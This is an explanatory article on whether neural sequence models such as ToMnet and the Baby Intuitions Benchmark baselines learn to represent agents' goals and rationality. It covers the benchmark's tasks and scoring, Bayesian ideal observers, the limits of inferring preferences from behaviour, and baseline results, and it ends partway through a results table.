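# Whether sequence models represent other agents' rationality and intentions

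## The question and the test most used to answer it

A sequence model is a neural network that takes an ordered series of inputs and predicts what comes next. Researchers in machine learning and developmental psychology have trained such networks on animations of a simple agent to predict its next move. They want to know whether the networks learn only the agent's habits of movement, or also its goal and how efficiently it pursues that goal.

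Suppose a small shape has to go around a wall to reach an object. It does this eight times, always by the shortest available route. Then the wall disappears, but the shape still takes the detour. An observer that had registered the shape's efficiency should find this surprising, because an efficient agent would have taken the straight path that was now open. Suppose instead that there was never a wall, and the shape had already taken the same curved path across open floor eight times. Its ninth detour should surprise the observer much less. The shape has shown no preference for shorter paths, so the observer has little reason to expect a straight one now. There may still be some reason to expect it if agents in general tend to be efficient, though studies of infants disagree on this.

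These experiments use some everyday words in a narrow sense. A rational agent takes an efficient path to its goal given the obstacles, and an irrational agent takes detours even though nothing blocks the direct path. An observer is a model that watches another agent and predicts its behaviour without acting itself. Calling an observer "surprised" means only that its prediction was far off.

### Three claims about an observer

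It is easy to run together three quite different claims about a model of this kind:

- **Accuracy:** the model predicts agents' actions well.
- **Adaptation:** the model's predictions for the same scene change with what this particular agent did before.
- **Representation:** the model holds an internal state that stands for the agent's rationality or its goal, and its predictions depend on that state.

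A network can predict agents' actions accurately without adapting to each agent. If every agent in the training data takes the shortest path, a network that always predicts the shortest path will nearly always be right, even if it ignores the agent's record. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) suggests this can happen in practice. A recurrent video model trained for the paper was almost perfect at telling efficient from inefficient paths, but it scored at chance when it had to treat rational and irrational agents differently.

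*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) uses two terms that help distinguish accuracy from adaptation. An observer's "general theory of mind" is its learned weights, which capture what all the agents in training had in common. Its "agent-specific theory of mind" is the summary it computes from watching one new agent. In statistical terms, the weights act as a prior (what to expect of an agent before seeing it act), and the summary turns this into a posterior (what to expect after seeing some of its behaviour). An observer can be accurate using the prior alone, but adaptation requires the posterior to differ between agents in a way that affects the predictions.

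Adaptation does not imply that a network represents the right thing about an agent, either. One of the observers that Gandhi and colleagues trained changed its predictions according to where an agent had gone before, but its internal summary tracked the location the agent used to visit and ignored which object stood there, even though the object was the agent's goal. The same can happen with efficiency. Eight clips with a wall look different from eight clips without one, and a network could react to that difference without computing how well the agent's path suited the scene.

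*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) describes a program for which the representation claim is true by design. The program keeps explicit, separate estimates of each agent's efficiency and of which objects the agent prefers, and it updates both as it observes the agent. Nobody writes such variables into a trained neural network, so any that exist were learned in training and researchers have to find them.

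### What the observer consists of

Most of the neural observers in this area descend from ToMnet, which Rabinowitz and colleagues built at DeepMind. They trained it on a long series of encounters with unfamiliar agents. Each time, the network received some past episodes of one agent's behaviour and had to predict what that agent would do in a new one. Its input included the full grid and the agent's movements, but not the agent's reward function, its policy (the rule by which it chose its actions) or a label identifying it. The network therefore had to use behaviour alone to infer how the agent differed from others. Rabinowitz and colleagues describe this as learning to learn about agents, or meta-learning.

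The observers in later work usually have three parts.

1. A *state encoder* turns a single frame of the scene into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. Call the vector for the current frame *h*.
2. A *context encoder* turns the agent's past behaviour into another vector, *c*, which the observer uses for all its later predictions about that agent.
3. A *prediction network* takes *c* and *h* together and outputs the agent's next action, or in some models the whole next frame of the video.

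ToMnet also had a "mental state net", which summarised what the agent had done so far in the current episode. The observers that Gandhi and colleagues trained to predict actions lack this module. Their only inputs are the current frame and the context vector, *c*, so an agent's past can affect the prediction only through *c*. If two agents with different pasts produce the same *c*, the observer must make identical predictions for them in identical scenes.

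A lot depends on the context encoder. The simplest kind is feed-forward. It takes a random sample of moments from the past clips, each consisting of a frame and the action that followed, encodes each moment separately and averages the results. Averaging does not preserve the order of the moments, so strictly speaking this is not a sequence model, and it is mainly used as a comparison.

A recurrent encoder reads the clip one step at a time and updates a memory as it goes. In these studies it is usually an LSTM (long short-term memory network), in which learned "gates" set how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new input to add at each step. The memory after the last step is the summary of the clip. Information from the first second can be lost, because it has to survive every later update to affect the summary. Gandhi and colleagues used a bidirectional LSTM, which reduces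 this problem somewhat by reading the clip both forwards and backwards.

A transformer encoder compares all the steps of the past behaviour directly, so the start and end of a walk are one comparison apart, however long the walk. For each step, it weights the other steps by a learned measure of relevance called attention, then updates its description of that step with a weighted mixture of the rest. It repeats this over several layers. *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2024) uses an encoder with six such layers. The encoder adds an extra slot that holds no frame to every clip, and the contents of that slot after the last layer serve as the clip's summary.

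The recurrent and transformer encoders both compress the agent's history. Neither has a component specifically for efficiency, so whether the compressed version keeps information about the agent's efficiency depends on what training rewarded. Both encoders summarise each past clip separately and then average the summaries, which loses the order of the clips. This probably matters little when the agent behaves the same way in all of them. The final vector is small, with 32 numbers in the action-predicting models of Gandhi and colleagues and 16 in their video model.

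### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Gandhi and colleagues published the Baby Intuitions Benchmark in 2021 so that researchers could give the same test to machines and infants. They criticized some earlier evaluations for offering fewer than a hundred sample episodes, too few to train a neural network on. They criticized others, including ToMnet's, for drawing training and test episodes from the same distribution, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has learned something abstract or only something about those episodes. AGENT, another benchmark from the same year, also tests whether a model predicts efficient movement towards a goal, but it has no irrational agents, so the Baby Intuitions Benchmark is a more direct test of whether an observer registers rationality.

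The videos show a ten-by-ten grid from above. Simple coloured shapes represent agents, objects, keys and locks. The shapes have no eyes or limbs, so movement is almost the only cue to which one is an agent. The agent can move along either axis or diagonally. Each episode has eight familiarisation trials, which show the agent's past behaviour, followed by one test trial.

The method comes from infant research, where psychologists call it violation of expectation. They show an infant a series of similar events and then one of two endings, and measure how long the infant looks; longer looking suggests surprise. Gandhi and colleagues generally arranged matters so that the unexpected ending resembles the familiarisation on the surface, while the expected ending looks less familiar but fits the agent's goal. An observer that merely expects more of the same will therefore get the pair wrong. (Hein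 and Diepold (2022), in *Winning Solution of the BIB MVCS Challenge 2022*, give these two descriptions the wrong way round in their summary of the benchmark, though their accounts of the individual tasks are correct.)

There are five families of task:

- **Preference:** an agent that always went to one of two objects should go to that object again after the two swap places.
- **Multi-agent:** a switch to the other object should be more surprising from the agent that showed the preference than from a newcomer.
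- **Inaccessible goal:** a switch to the other object should be less surprising when walls enclose the preferred one.
- **Instrumental action:** an agent that used a key to remove a barrier should go for the key only while the barrier blocks its goal.
- **Efficient action:** a rational agent should take the efficient path when the obstacles change.

The efficient-action family consists of a *path control*, a *time control* and an irrational-agent task. In the path control, the agent's unexpected route is exactly the one it took before, which is now a detour because the barrier has gone or moved. In the time control, the object starts closer to the agent, so that the unexpected detour takes as long as the efficient path and an observer cannot succeed by reacting to how long the walk takes.

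In the benchmark, "multi-agent" means that different agents appear in different trials and do not interact. In research on games, it means that several agents act in a shared environment and affect one another's results. Success on the benchmark's multi-agent task would show that an observer can keep two agents' records apart, but not how well it would do against an opponent.

### What the models see in training

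Before the test a model goes through background training, for which the benchmark supplies 28,000 episodes in four tasks:

| Training task | What happens | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | An agent walks to one object, somewhere in the grid | 10,000 |
| No-navigation preference | Two objects lie very close to the agent, which always picks the same one | 10,000 |
| Single object, multiple agents | One object lies very close to the agent, and at some point in the episode a new agent takes over | 4,000 |
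| Agent-blocked instrumental action | A removable barrier encloses the agent, which uses a key to get out and then walks to the object | 4,000 |

The training episodes have the same form as the test episodes, with eight familiarisation trials and a ninth to predict, but they all end in the expected way, so the model never sees a violation. It also receives no labels marking outcomes as plausible or implausible, and learns only to predict the next action or frame as accurately as possible. The test tasks then require it to combine what it learned from different training tasks. In the preference test, for instance, it must combine consistent choice between two objects, which it saw only at very short range, with navigation across the grid, which it saw only with a single object.

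Hein and Diepold point out that this training set contains no irrational agents, so efficiency is constant throughout it. Gandhi and colleagues note in their appendix that only the preference task requires a model to take the familiarisation trials into account. In the other three tasks, a model can predict well from the current frame alone. Training therefore rewards a model for predicting efficient movement accurately, but does not directly reward it for estimating how efficient a given agent is.

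### The irrational-agent task

In most of the benchmark, the two members of a test pair have the same familiarisation trials but different endings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that some pairs work "vice versa". The pairs in the irrational-agent task are of this kind, with different familiarisation trials and the same ending.

In one history, a rational agent takes an efficient path to its goal, curving around a fixed black barrier. In the other, an irrational agent takes the same curved paths with no barrier in the way. The test trial then shows the agent taking an inefficient path to its goal. Gandhi and colleagues hold that an observer should find this unexpected from the rational agent and have no particular expectation about the irrational one. The benchmark nevertheless treats the second case as "expected", and measures only whether the inefficient path surprises the observer more after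 the rational agent's history than after the irrational agent's.

Because the paths in the two histories match, an encoder that recorded only the shape of the agent's movements would produce the same vector for both. Its prediction error at test would then also be the same, and it could do no better than chance. To separate the histories, the encoder has to register something about the barrier as well. Ideally this would be how the barrier relates to the path, but the histories also differ in whether the barrier is present.

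The irrational-agent task, which is used to test machines, is easily confused with the inefficient-agent task that Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) gave infants in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*. Every infant first watched an agent take needless detours, then saw that agent take an efficient path in one clip and an inefficient path in another. The history stays fixed and the ending varies, so the task measures whether the observer still expects efficiency from an agent that has shown none. The irrational-agent task measures whether the agent's history makes a difference. An observer that expected efficiency from every agent, and was equally surprised by every detour, would show a clear expectation on the inefficient-agent task but score at chance on the irrational-agent task. Hein and Diepold use the name "inefficient-agent task" for the machine task.

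### How the scoring works

As the test trial plays, the model predicts each step. Gandhi and colleagues compute the error of every prediction and use the largest as the measure of the model's surprise at the whole trial. For models that predict actions, the error is the squared difference between the predicted and actual change in the agent's position, on a scale where 0.01 corresponds to a miss of about two pixels in a frame 200 pixels wide.

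This example from the irrational-agent task uses invented errors. In both columns, the agent takes the same five-step detour and leaves the straight line to its goal at step 2.

| Step | Error after an efficient history | Error after an inefficient history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| **Highest** | **0.36** | **0.25** |

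The highest error is larger after the efficient history, so the observer gets this pair right. The result would have been the same with 0.26 against 0.25, because the size of the gap doesn't count. The expectation score is the percentage of pairs the observer gets right, and chance is 50%.

Using the highest error instead of the average can change whether an observer passes a pair. In the invented example, the average error is 0.106 after the efficient history and 0.126 after the inefficient one, so the observer would have failed the same pair if scored on the average. Gandhi and colleagues chose the highest error because the alternatives they tried, including the average, consistently gave their models lower scores. Hein and Diepold, whose observer is a transformer that works on video, found that the average gave higher scores on most tasks, and they report both figures. The highest error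 can capture the moment when an efficient agent turns off the straight line, which is the most informative part of a detour and which an average dilutes with many easy steps. However, it also lets a single bad prediction decide a pair for reasons unrelated to efficiency.

Some models do not use prediction error. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model converts several measures of surprise into a plausibility rating, using classifiers with weights tuned on synthetic episodes. Bortoletto and colleagues leave that model out of their comparison partly for this reason, and it seems wrong to treat its scores and those of the neural observers as measures of the same thing.

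Finally, how to interpret a score near 50% depends on the number of pairs. Hein and Diepold count 890 episodes in the irrational-agent task. If each episode is one pair, an observer guessing at random would score between about 46.7% and 53.3% 95% of the time.

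## Theory: how an ideal observer would infer rationality and goals

An ideal observer knows every kind of agent it might meet, how common each kind is, and how each would act in any situation. As it watches a new agent, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each kind, then predicts the agent's next move by averaging over the kinds, weighted by those probabilities. It is called ideal because no other use of the same information gives better predictions on average. The calculation is a useful standard for neural networks because it specifies how much an agent's past behavior should change the prediction.

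Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote a program of this kind. Their hierarchical model estimates an agent's lasting traits, which carry over from one clip to the next, and separately estimates the agent's goal in the current clip.

### Preferences, efficiency and the choice of action

Each agent in the model has two traits, a preference θ (theta) and an efficiency β (beta). θ lists the probability that the agent will choose each object as its goal. The observer's prior over θ is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a list of probabilities. Its parameters work like counts of past choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues start every count at 1, so the prior favours no object.

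The observer updates by adding each choice to that agent's counts. If an agent chooses the blue object over the red one eight times, its counts go from 1 and 1 to 9 and 1, and the observer gives blue a probability of 9/10 on the next trial. A new agent's counts are still 1 and 1, so each object gets a probability of 1/2. If walls enclose one of the objects, the program removes it from the list and rescales the remaining probabilities.

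The second trait, β, sets how reliably the agent acts on its goal. To use it, the program first needs a value for every possible move. Q(s,a) is the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and then following the cheapest route to the goal. A straight step costs 1 and a diagonal step costs √2, so Q is simply the total remaining cost with a minus sign in front. The agent's policy π(a|s), the probability that it takes action *a* in state *s*, is then:

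π(a|s) = exp(β·Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s,a′))

Here exp is the exponential function, and the sum runs over all available actions *a′* so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Boltzmann policy, usually shortened to π(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s,a)). The probabilities depend only on differences in Q. If one action's Q is higher than another's by *d*, the agent is exp(β·d) times as likely to take it. At β = 0, the agent is equally likely to take any action. As β grows, it comes to take the best action almost every time.

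The prior on β is an inverse-gamma distribution, which covers the positive numbers and has a long tail towards large values. Both of its parameters are set to 1, so its density is proportional to exp(−1/β)/β². To keep the computation fast, the program considers only five values of β, from 0.2 to 0.8, and rescales their densities to sum to 1. This gives β = 0.2 about 8% of the prior and β = 0.8 about 22%, so the prior mildly favours efficiency.

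Even an agent with the top value, β = 0.8, is rather unreliable. When one of two moves is better by one unit, it takes the worse one 31% of the time. But a walk consists of many moves, and the evidence from each one multiplies. If an agent makes ten such choices and takes the better move every time, the odds of β = 0.8 against β = 0.2 rise almost tenfold.

### From estimates to surprise

As a test trial plays, the program updates its estimates at every step and records three measures of surprise:

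1. The largest shift in its estimate of the agent's current goal since the trial began.
2. The largest shift in its estimate of β since the trial began.
3. How improbable the least predictable observation was under the whole model, relative to the probability of the trial's first frame.

The first two measures use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. It is 0 when the lists agree and 1 when they have no overlap. A separate logistic curve turns each measure into a plausibility rating between 0 and 1. The trial's plausibility is the product of the three ratings, so one very low rating makes the trial implausible.

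In the multi-agent task, an agent that has chosen blue eight times now goes to red. The observer began the trial with probabilities of 0.9 for blue and 0.1 for red and ends nearly certain of red, a shift of about 0.9. When a newcomer makes the same walk, the observer's probability of red rises from 0.5 to near certainty, a shift of about 0.5. With Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' weights for this measure, the plausibility ratings are roughly 0.01 for the familiar agent and 0.51 for the newcomer. The program correctly rates the familiar agent's move as less plausible because it keeps a separate θ for each agent.

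The irrational-agent task depends on β in the same way. An efficient history moves the estimate of β towards high values. Curving around a wall still counts as efficient when there is no shorter path, because Q takes the wall into account. If the agent then makes a detour across open floor, the estimate drops sharply. After an inefficient history the estimate is already low, so another detour hardly changes it. An agent that has always taken detours and suddenly goes straight also counts as somewhat surprising.

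The program scored 96.6% on the irrational-agent task and 99.2% on the multi-agent task, far above the networks that Gandhi and colleagues trained. Its lowest score was 94.9%, on the path control task.

### Does the tuning explain the scores?

Bortoletto and colleagues object to the program's strong assumptions and tuned classifiers, and point out that the synthetic episodes resemble the evaluation set. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generated 220 of the synthetic episodes, which gave the program labelled examples of violations that the neural observers lacked.

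Still, the tuning could do little to produce these results. It set two numbers for each of the first two measures, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose the two for the third by hand. More importantly, a logistic curve preserves order. Suppose a detour shifts the estimate of β more after one history than after the other, and the other two measures are equal. As long as more surprise lowers the rating, the trial with the larger shift gets the lower rating whatever the exact weights. The weights can change the result of a pair only when the measures disagree. The score could not have reached 96.6% unless at least one measure already separated the two histories in nearly every pair. The paper doesn't give scores for each measure alone, so it is unclear which one contributes most.

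The program's strong assumptions matter more. It starts with the idea that agents have goals, the exact cost of every route, and the rules for keys and locks. It also reads the positions of objects from data files instead of video. Bortoletto and colleagues build their own network's input from such files, so this advantage is not unique to the program, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report similar performance from a variant that extracts the objects from 3D observations. The scores are good evidence that the clips contain enough information to solve the irrational-agent task, and that an estimate of efficiency is enough to solve it. They don't show whether a network could learn to make such an estimate from background training.

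### How many detours it takes

To see the role of the prior more clearly, suppose that an agent repeatedly chooses between a direct route and a detour that is one unit worse. The agent is either random (β = 0) or efficient (β = 3). A random agent takes the detour half the time, while an efficient agent takes it with probability 1/(1 + e³), or about 0.047.

By Bayes' rule, each detour multiplies the odds that the agent is efficient by 0.047/0.5, or divides them by about 10.5. A prior of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1, so one detour lowers the odds to about 0.85 to 1, a probability of 0.46.

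| Detours seen | Prior 0.9 | Prior 0.999 | Prior 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 4 | less than 0.01 | 0.07 | 1 |

With a prior of 0.999, the posterior falls to 0.46 after three detours and 0.07 after four, so the much stronger prior requires only two more observations. Eight detours, one for each familiarisation trial, would bring prior odds of 150 million to one down to about 1 to 1. No number of detours would lower a prior of exactly 1, because it gives the alternative zero probability, which evidence cannot increase.

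Direct moves carry less information than detours because a random agent also takes the direct route half the time. Each direct move multiplies the odds that the agent is rational by only about 1.9, so one detour cancels between three and four direct moves.

This produces the pattern that the irrational-agent task tests for. An observer with a prior of 0.9 that the agent is rational gives the same detour a probability of about 0.05 after eight direct moves and about 0.5 after eight detours. An observer with a prior of 1 gives it 0.047 in both cases, so it scores at chance.

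A network trained only on efficient agents would not necessarily end up in the last column of the table. A statistician who had seen only efficient agents, 28,000 of them, and started with no view about how common irrational agents were, would put the chance that the next one was irrational at about 1 in 28,000. Five detours by that agent would be enough to make the statistician think it was probably irrational.

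The statistician, however, starts with the hypothesis of a random agent and knows what behaviour it predicts. A network whose training data include no inefficient agents has no examples to learn this from. When it is first given a history of eight detours in a row, its response depends on how its weights happen to generalise, because no training example corrected its predictions after such a history. The response might be sensible, but the training gives no particular reason to expect that.

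### Why a trained network can approximate this inference

A network can learn to behave like an ideal observer without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it. Consider a network that outputs a probability for each possible next action, and whose training penalises it by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the action that followed. For any given history, the average penalty is smallest when the network's probabilities match how often each action really follows that history in the training population. Those frequencies are:

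P(a|history) = Σ P(k|history) · π_k(a)

The sum runs over the kinds of agent *k*. It weights each kind's probability of taking the action, π_k(a), by the probability of that kind given the history. An ideal observer would compute this average. Training pushes the network towards the same output, however the network computes it internally.

The action-predicting observers on the benchmark minimise squared error instead, so their best prediction is the mean of the same distribution. The mean still depends on what kind of agent the history suggests, but it loses some information. For example, if an agent is equally likely to go left or right, the best prediction is that it stays put.

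The argument assumes a network with enough capacity, enough training, and histories like those it trained on. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested the argument in a case simple enough to compute the exact Bayesian answer. Their agents had no goals. Each chose among five actions (up, down, left, right and stay) with fixed probabilities, regardless of what was in the grid. The agents came in "species", which differed in a parameter α. With α = 0.01, an agent almost always repeated one action, such as left for one agent and up for another. With α = 3, most agents mixed their actions more evenly.

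Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a separate ToMnet for each species, each on 1,000 agents. The network received zero to ten past episodes of an agent, each cut down to a single action, and predicted the agent's first action in a new grid. The context encoder for this experiment included a recurrent network, though a wide range of designs gave similar results.

The ideal observer predicts an agent's next action by counting its past actions, as with preferences above. If an agent has taken an action *n* times out of *N*, the probability that it does so again is (α + n)/(5α + N). Before any observation, this is 0.2 for both species. After one move to the left, the probability of another is 0.96 if α = 0.01 but only 0.25 if α = 3. The same evidence should therefore lead to very different predictions, depending on the population the observer learned from. The trained networks closely approximated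 these probabilities. Each had in effect learned a prior from the species it was trained on and applied it to all agents, so it predicted new agents from that species better than agents from others.

Rabinowitz and colleagues then trained one network on a mixture of the α = 0.01 and α = 3 species. An ideal observer must now infer which species an agent belongs to as well as which actions it favours. The first action gives no evidence about the species, because each action is equally likely under either. If the two species are equally common, the probability that the agent belongs to the near-deterministic species (α = 0.01) rises to about 0.79 when the second action repeats the first and falls to about 0.05 when it differs. The network learned to model two kinds of agent and adjusted its predictions to suit each. Rabinowitz and colleagues say these results should be unsurprising given earlier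 theory on learning to learn, and treat them as a demonstration that the first step in reasoning about agents is a problem of inference.

The mixed experiment gives encouraging but limited evidence about rationality. The network inferred how predictable an agent was, which resembles inferring β. But predictability can be judged from the actions alone, while efficiency also depends on the agent's goal and the obstacles in its way. For example, an agent that always goes left is highly predictable, but whether it is efficient depends on its goal.

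Another of their experiments comes closer, with agents that had goals. Each agent got a reward for reaching one of four objects, planned its route perfectly, and lost 0.01 for each move. For 20% of the agents, Rabinowitz and colleagues raised this penalty to 0.5, so these agents generally went to the nearest object. The network could tell the two groups apart from a single past episode. If an agent had gone far out of its way for the orange object, the network predicted that it would do so again from anywhere in a new grid. If it had taken the closest object, the network mostly predicted another nearby choice. These predictions take into account both the agent's goal and the layout. However, the network is detecting a difference in preferences rather than in rationality, because both groups of agents are fully rational.

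### One behaviour, many explanations

An agent's preferences are hard to separate from its rationality because β and Q appear in the Boltzmann policy only as a product. An agent with β = 3 that loses one unit of value by taking a detour behaves exactly like an agent with β = 1 that loses three. A low β could therefore mean that an agent plans badly or that it hardly minds the extra distance. Behaviour alone doesn't determine whether to hold the step penalty or the quality of planning fixed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set the step penalty at 1 for every agent, so their program attributes all such variation to efficiency. Rabinowitz and colleagues fixed the quality of planning and varied the step penalty in their experiment with penalised moves.

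Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general version of this. They describe an agent by a reward function *R*, which captures what it wants, and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, *p(R)*, and has to infer both *R* and *p* from it. They proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. Their one-line proof uses the planner that ignores its input and always produces that policy.

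Take a shape that always curves across open floor on its way to a blue object. These explanations fit it equally well:

| What the shape wants | How it chooses its actions |
|---|---|
| To reach the blue object cheaply | It plans badly |
| To walk exactly this curve | It always takes the best action |
| Nothing | It follows the curve by rote |
| To avoid walking this curve | It always takes the worst action |

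Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover an agent's rewards from its behaviour. An observer can resolve some ambiguities by watching the agent in more environments, but more observation does not necessarily resolve the ambiguity between rationality and goals. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, and different combinations of rationality and goals still explain its behaviour equally well.

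Simplicity gives little reason to reject the last three explanations in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that generates a description of something. Any explanation that fits the behaviour can also generate it, and a few more lines of code can turn the behaviour into any of those three explanations. They are therefore never much longer than the shortest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that if a planner and a reward fit the behaviour, so does the pair with both signs reversed, which describes an agent that pursues the opposite goal and gets everything backwards. Reversing two signs takes almost no extra code, so simplicity gives very little reason to prefer either pair.

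They also claim that the true explanation of human behaviour is much more complex than the trivial ones, but their arguments for this are weaker. They point out that a faithful account of human biases needs a great deal of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But human behaviour is just as intricate, so the true pair of planner and reward could be complex and still be the shortest way to generate it. The argument might also rule out simplicity as a guide to the laws of physics, since one can always put the entire history of the universe into the "initial conditions" and leave the laws empty, but few people draw that conclusion. The reversed signs are the more serious difficulty, because that result doesn't depend on any claim about how complex people are.

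The explanations in the table all predict the same behavior from the shape, so an observer that adopted the wrong one could still make perfect predictions. But a system that acted on the reversed goal would work against the agent it was meant to help. Because the predictions match, passing the irrational-agent task can't settle which explanation an observer has learned. After a history of needless detours, an observer could find another detour less surprising because it represents the agent as inefficient, or because it represents the agent as liking curved paths, which has nothing to do with rationality.

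People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and argue that no amount of observation could supply them. In their survey *(Ir)rationality in AI*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) describe a similar problem in practice. Methods for modelling an opponent often need restrictive assumptions that already require some knowledge of the agent, and the field has no single definition of a rational agent.

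The Boltzmann policy is one such assumption. It treats agents as mostly doing what is good for their goals, and their mistakes as noise. The benchmark's irrational agents fit this only loosely, because they walk the same curves that an efficient agent would take around a wall, which is much more regular than random error. The program still passes because a low β fits those curves less badly than a high one. With people, the mismatch can cause more serious errors. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. We would conclude that the student underestimated the work, as people regularly do, not that the student wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline. A model in which mistakes are random can't represent this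 consistent tendency to underestimate.

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead of assuming one. They used a neural network that can represent planning algorithms and tested it on simulated agents that moved around a grid with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. To get around the impossibility result, they assumed that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks. The reversed explanation is also consistent across tasks, so they further assumed either that the agent is close to optimal or that the observer knows the agent's true rewards in some of the tasks and can learn its planning style from those.

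Learning the planner sometimes recovered the rewards better than assuming the wrong bias did. But the neural planner was less accurate than an exact one, and this made the inferred rewards worse by far more than learning improved them, even when the observer had access to some true rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need to combine learning with what people already know about human biases. Their 2019 results cover one type of neural planner, so they are weak evidence about what larger networks could do now.

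An agent's irrationality can help an observer infer its goal if the observer knows what form the irrationality takes. *Human irrationality* (2021) includes an example with a hole and two possible rewards. A rational agent moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so its behaviour doesn't show which one is larger. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals its preference. Irrationality has the opposite effect under the Boltzmann policy, where an agent's choices reveal less about its goal as β approaches 0. How much an observer can learn about goals therefore depends on the kind of irrationality as well as the amount.

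Looking inside an agent can sometimes distinguish between explanations that fit its behaviour equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling in a poker game against Bob. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have guessed from his confidence that he has the better hand. She calls either way, but examining her decision procedure would show whether she was estimating the cards or reading Bob. The observer would still have to establish that the variables in the procedure mean what their names suggest.

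## Tests of recurrent encoders

Gandhi and colleagues released the benchmark in 2021 and trained three neural observers on its background episodes. Two of the observers use an LSTM to summarise the agent's past, and their results are still the main evidence on whether a recurrent encoder represents an agent's rationality.

### The three baselines

BC-MLP and BC-RNN predict the agent's next action. BC stands for behaviour cloning, training a network to reproduce the actions in recorded examples. People usually do this to get a network that can act, but here its output is used only as a prediction. BC-MLP's context encoder is a feed-forward network (a multilayer perceptron), while BC-RNN's is a bidirectional LSTM. The third observer, Video-RNN, also has a bidirectional LSTM, but it predicts the whole next frame of the video.

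BC-RNN works like this:

1. It samples the video at three frames per second and shrinks each frame to 84 by 84 pixels.
2. A convolutional network, the state encoder, turns each frame into a vector of 256 numbers. Gandhi and colleagues trained this part beforehand to predict the vectors of later frames from those of earlier ones.
3. The model joins each frame's vector to the action that followed, which is simply how far the agent moved along each axis.
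4. For each familiarisation trial, the LSTM reads up to 30 of these frame-action pairs in order, which covers about ten seconds, and outputs one vector for the trial.
5. The model averages the eight trial vectors into a single context vector of 32 numbers.
6. At each moment of the test trial, a feed-forward network takes the context vector and the current frame's vector and outputs two numbers, the agent's predicted movement along each axis.

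BC-MLP replaces steps 4 and 5 with an average over randomly sampled frame-action pairs, 30 in training and 100 at test.

Video-RNN receives only frames, so it must infer the agent's movements from changes in the picture. A convolutional network encodes each frame, the LSTM turns each trial into a vector of 16 numbers, and the model averages the vectors from the eight trials. It then attaches this average to every pixel of the current test frame, so each pixel has three colour values plus the same 16 numbers about the agent. The result goes to a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks an image to capture its overall layout and then enlarges it again, with shortcuts that preserve fine detail. The U-Net predicts the next frame.

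An action-predicting model has to output a single movement, while the video model can express uncertainty by drawing a faint agent in two places at once. In one background episode, the video model drew a faint blue smear near the yellow object and a stronger one near the magenta object, which the blue agent preferred.

All three designs come from ToMnet. In the 2018 experiments with goal-seeking agents, Rabinowitz and colleagues used a 64-channel LSTM to read each full past episode, then summed the resulting vectors instead of averaging them. This change hardly matters when there are always eight trials, because the sum is always eight times the average. ToMnet often received a varying number of episodes, in which case a sum can also indicate how many the observer has seen.

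The missing mental state net may matter more. Rabinowitz and colleagues measured how much it helped ToMnet predict the actions of unfamiliar agents trained by reinforcement learning. The average loss (lower is better) was 1.12 with no information about the agent's behaviour, 0.86 with a summary of past episodes, and 0.73 with the current episode as well. Some of those agents had memory, so the current episode was probably more informative there than it would be on the benchmark. Still, without this net, the baselines of Gandhi and colleagues can't use the opening steps of a detour to predict the rest.

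Gandhi and colleagues also tried offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded behaviour and a reward. They based the reward on the agent's distance from its goal. The method performed much like behaviour cloning, so they did not consider it further.

### What the baselines scored

The models learned their training tasks well. Gandhi and colleagues held back 20% of the background episodes, and on these the action-predicting models typically missed by about three to four and a half pixels in a frame 200 pixels wide. The test tasks produced a much more uneven set of scores, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reprint alongside their own:

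| Test task | Video-RNN | BC-RNN | BC-MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 47.6 | 48.3 | 26.3 |
| Multi-agent | 50.3 | 48.2 | 48.7 |
| Inaccessible goal | 74.0 | 81.6 | 76.9 |
| Efficient action: path control | 99.2 | 92.8 | 94.0 |
| Efficient action: time control | 99.9 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Efficient action: irrational agent | 50.1 | 56.5 | 73.8 |
| Instrumental action: no barrier | 99.7 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
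| Instrumental action: barrier not in the way | 77.0 | 78.2 | 55.2 |
| Instrumental action: barrier blocks the goal | 62.9 | 56.8 | 47.1 |

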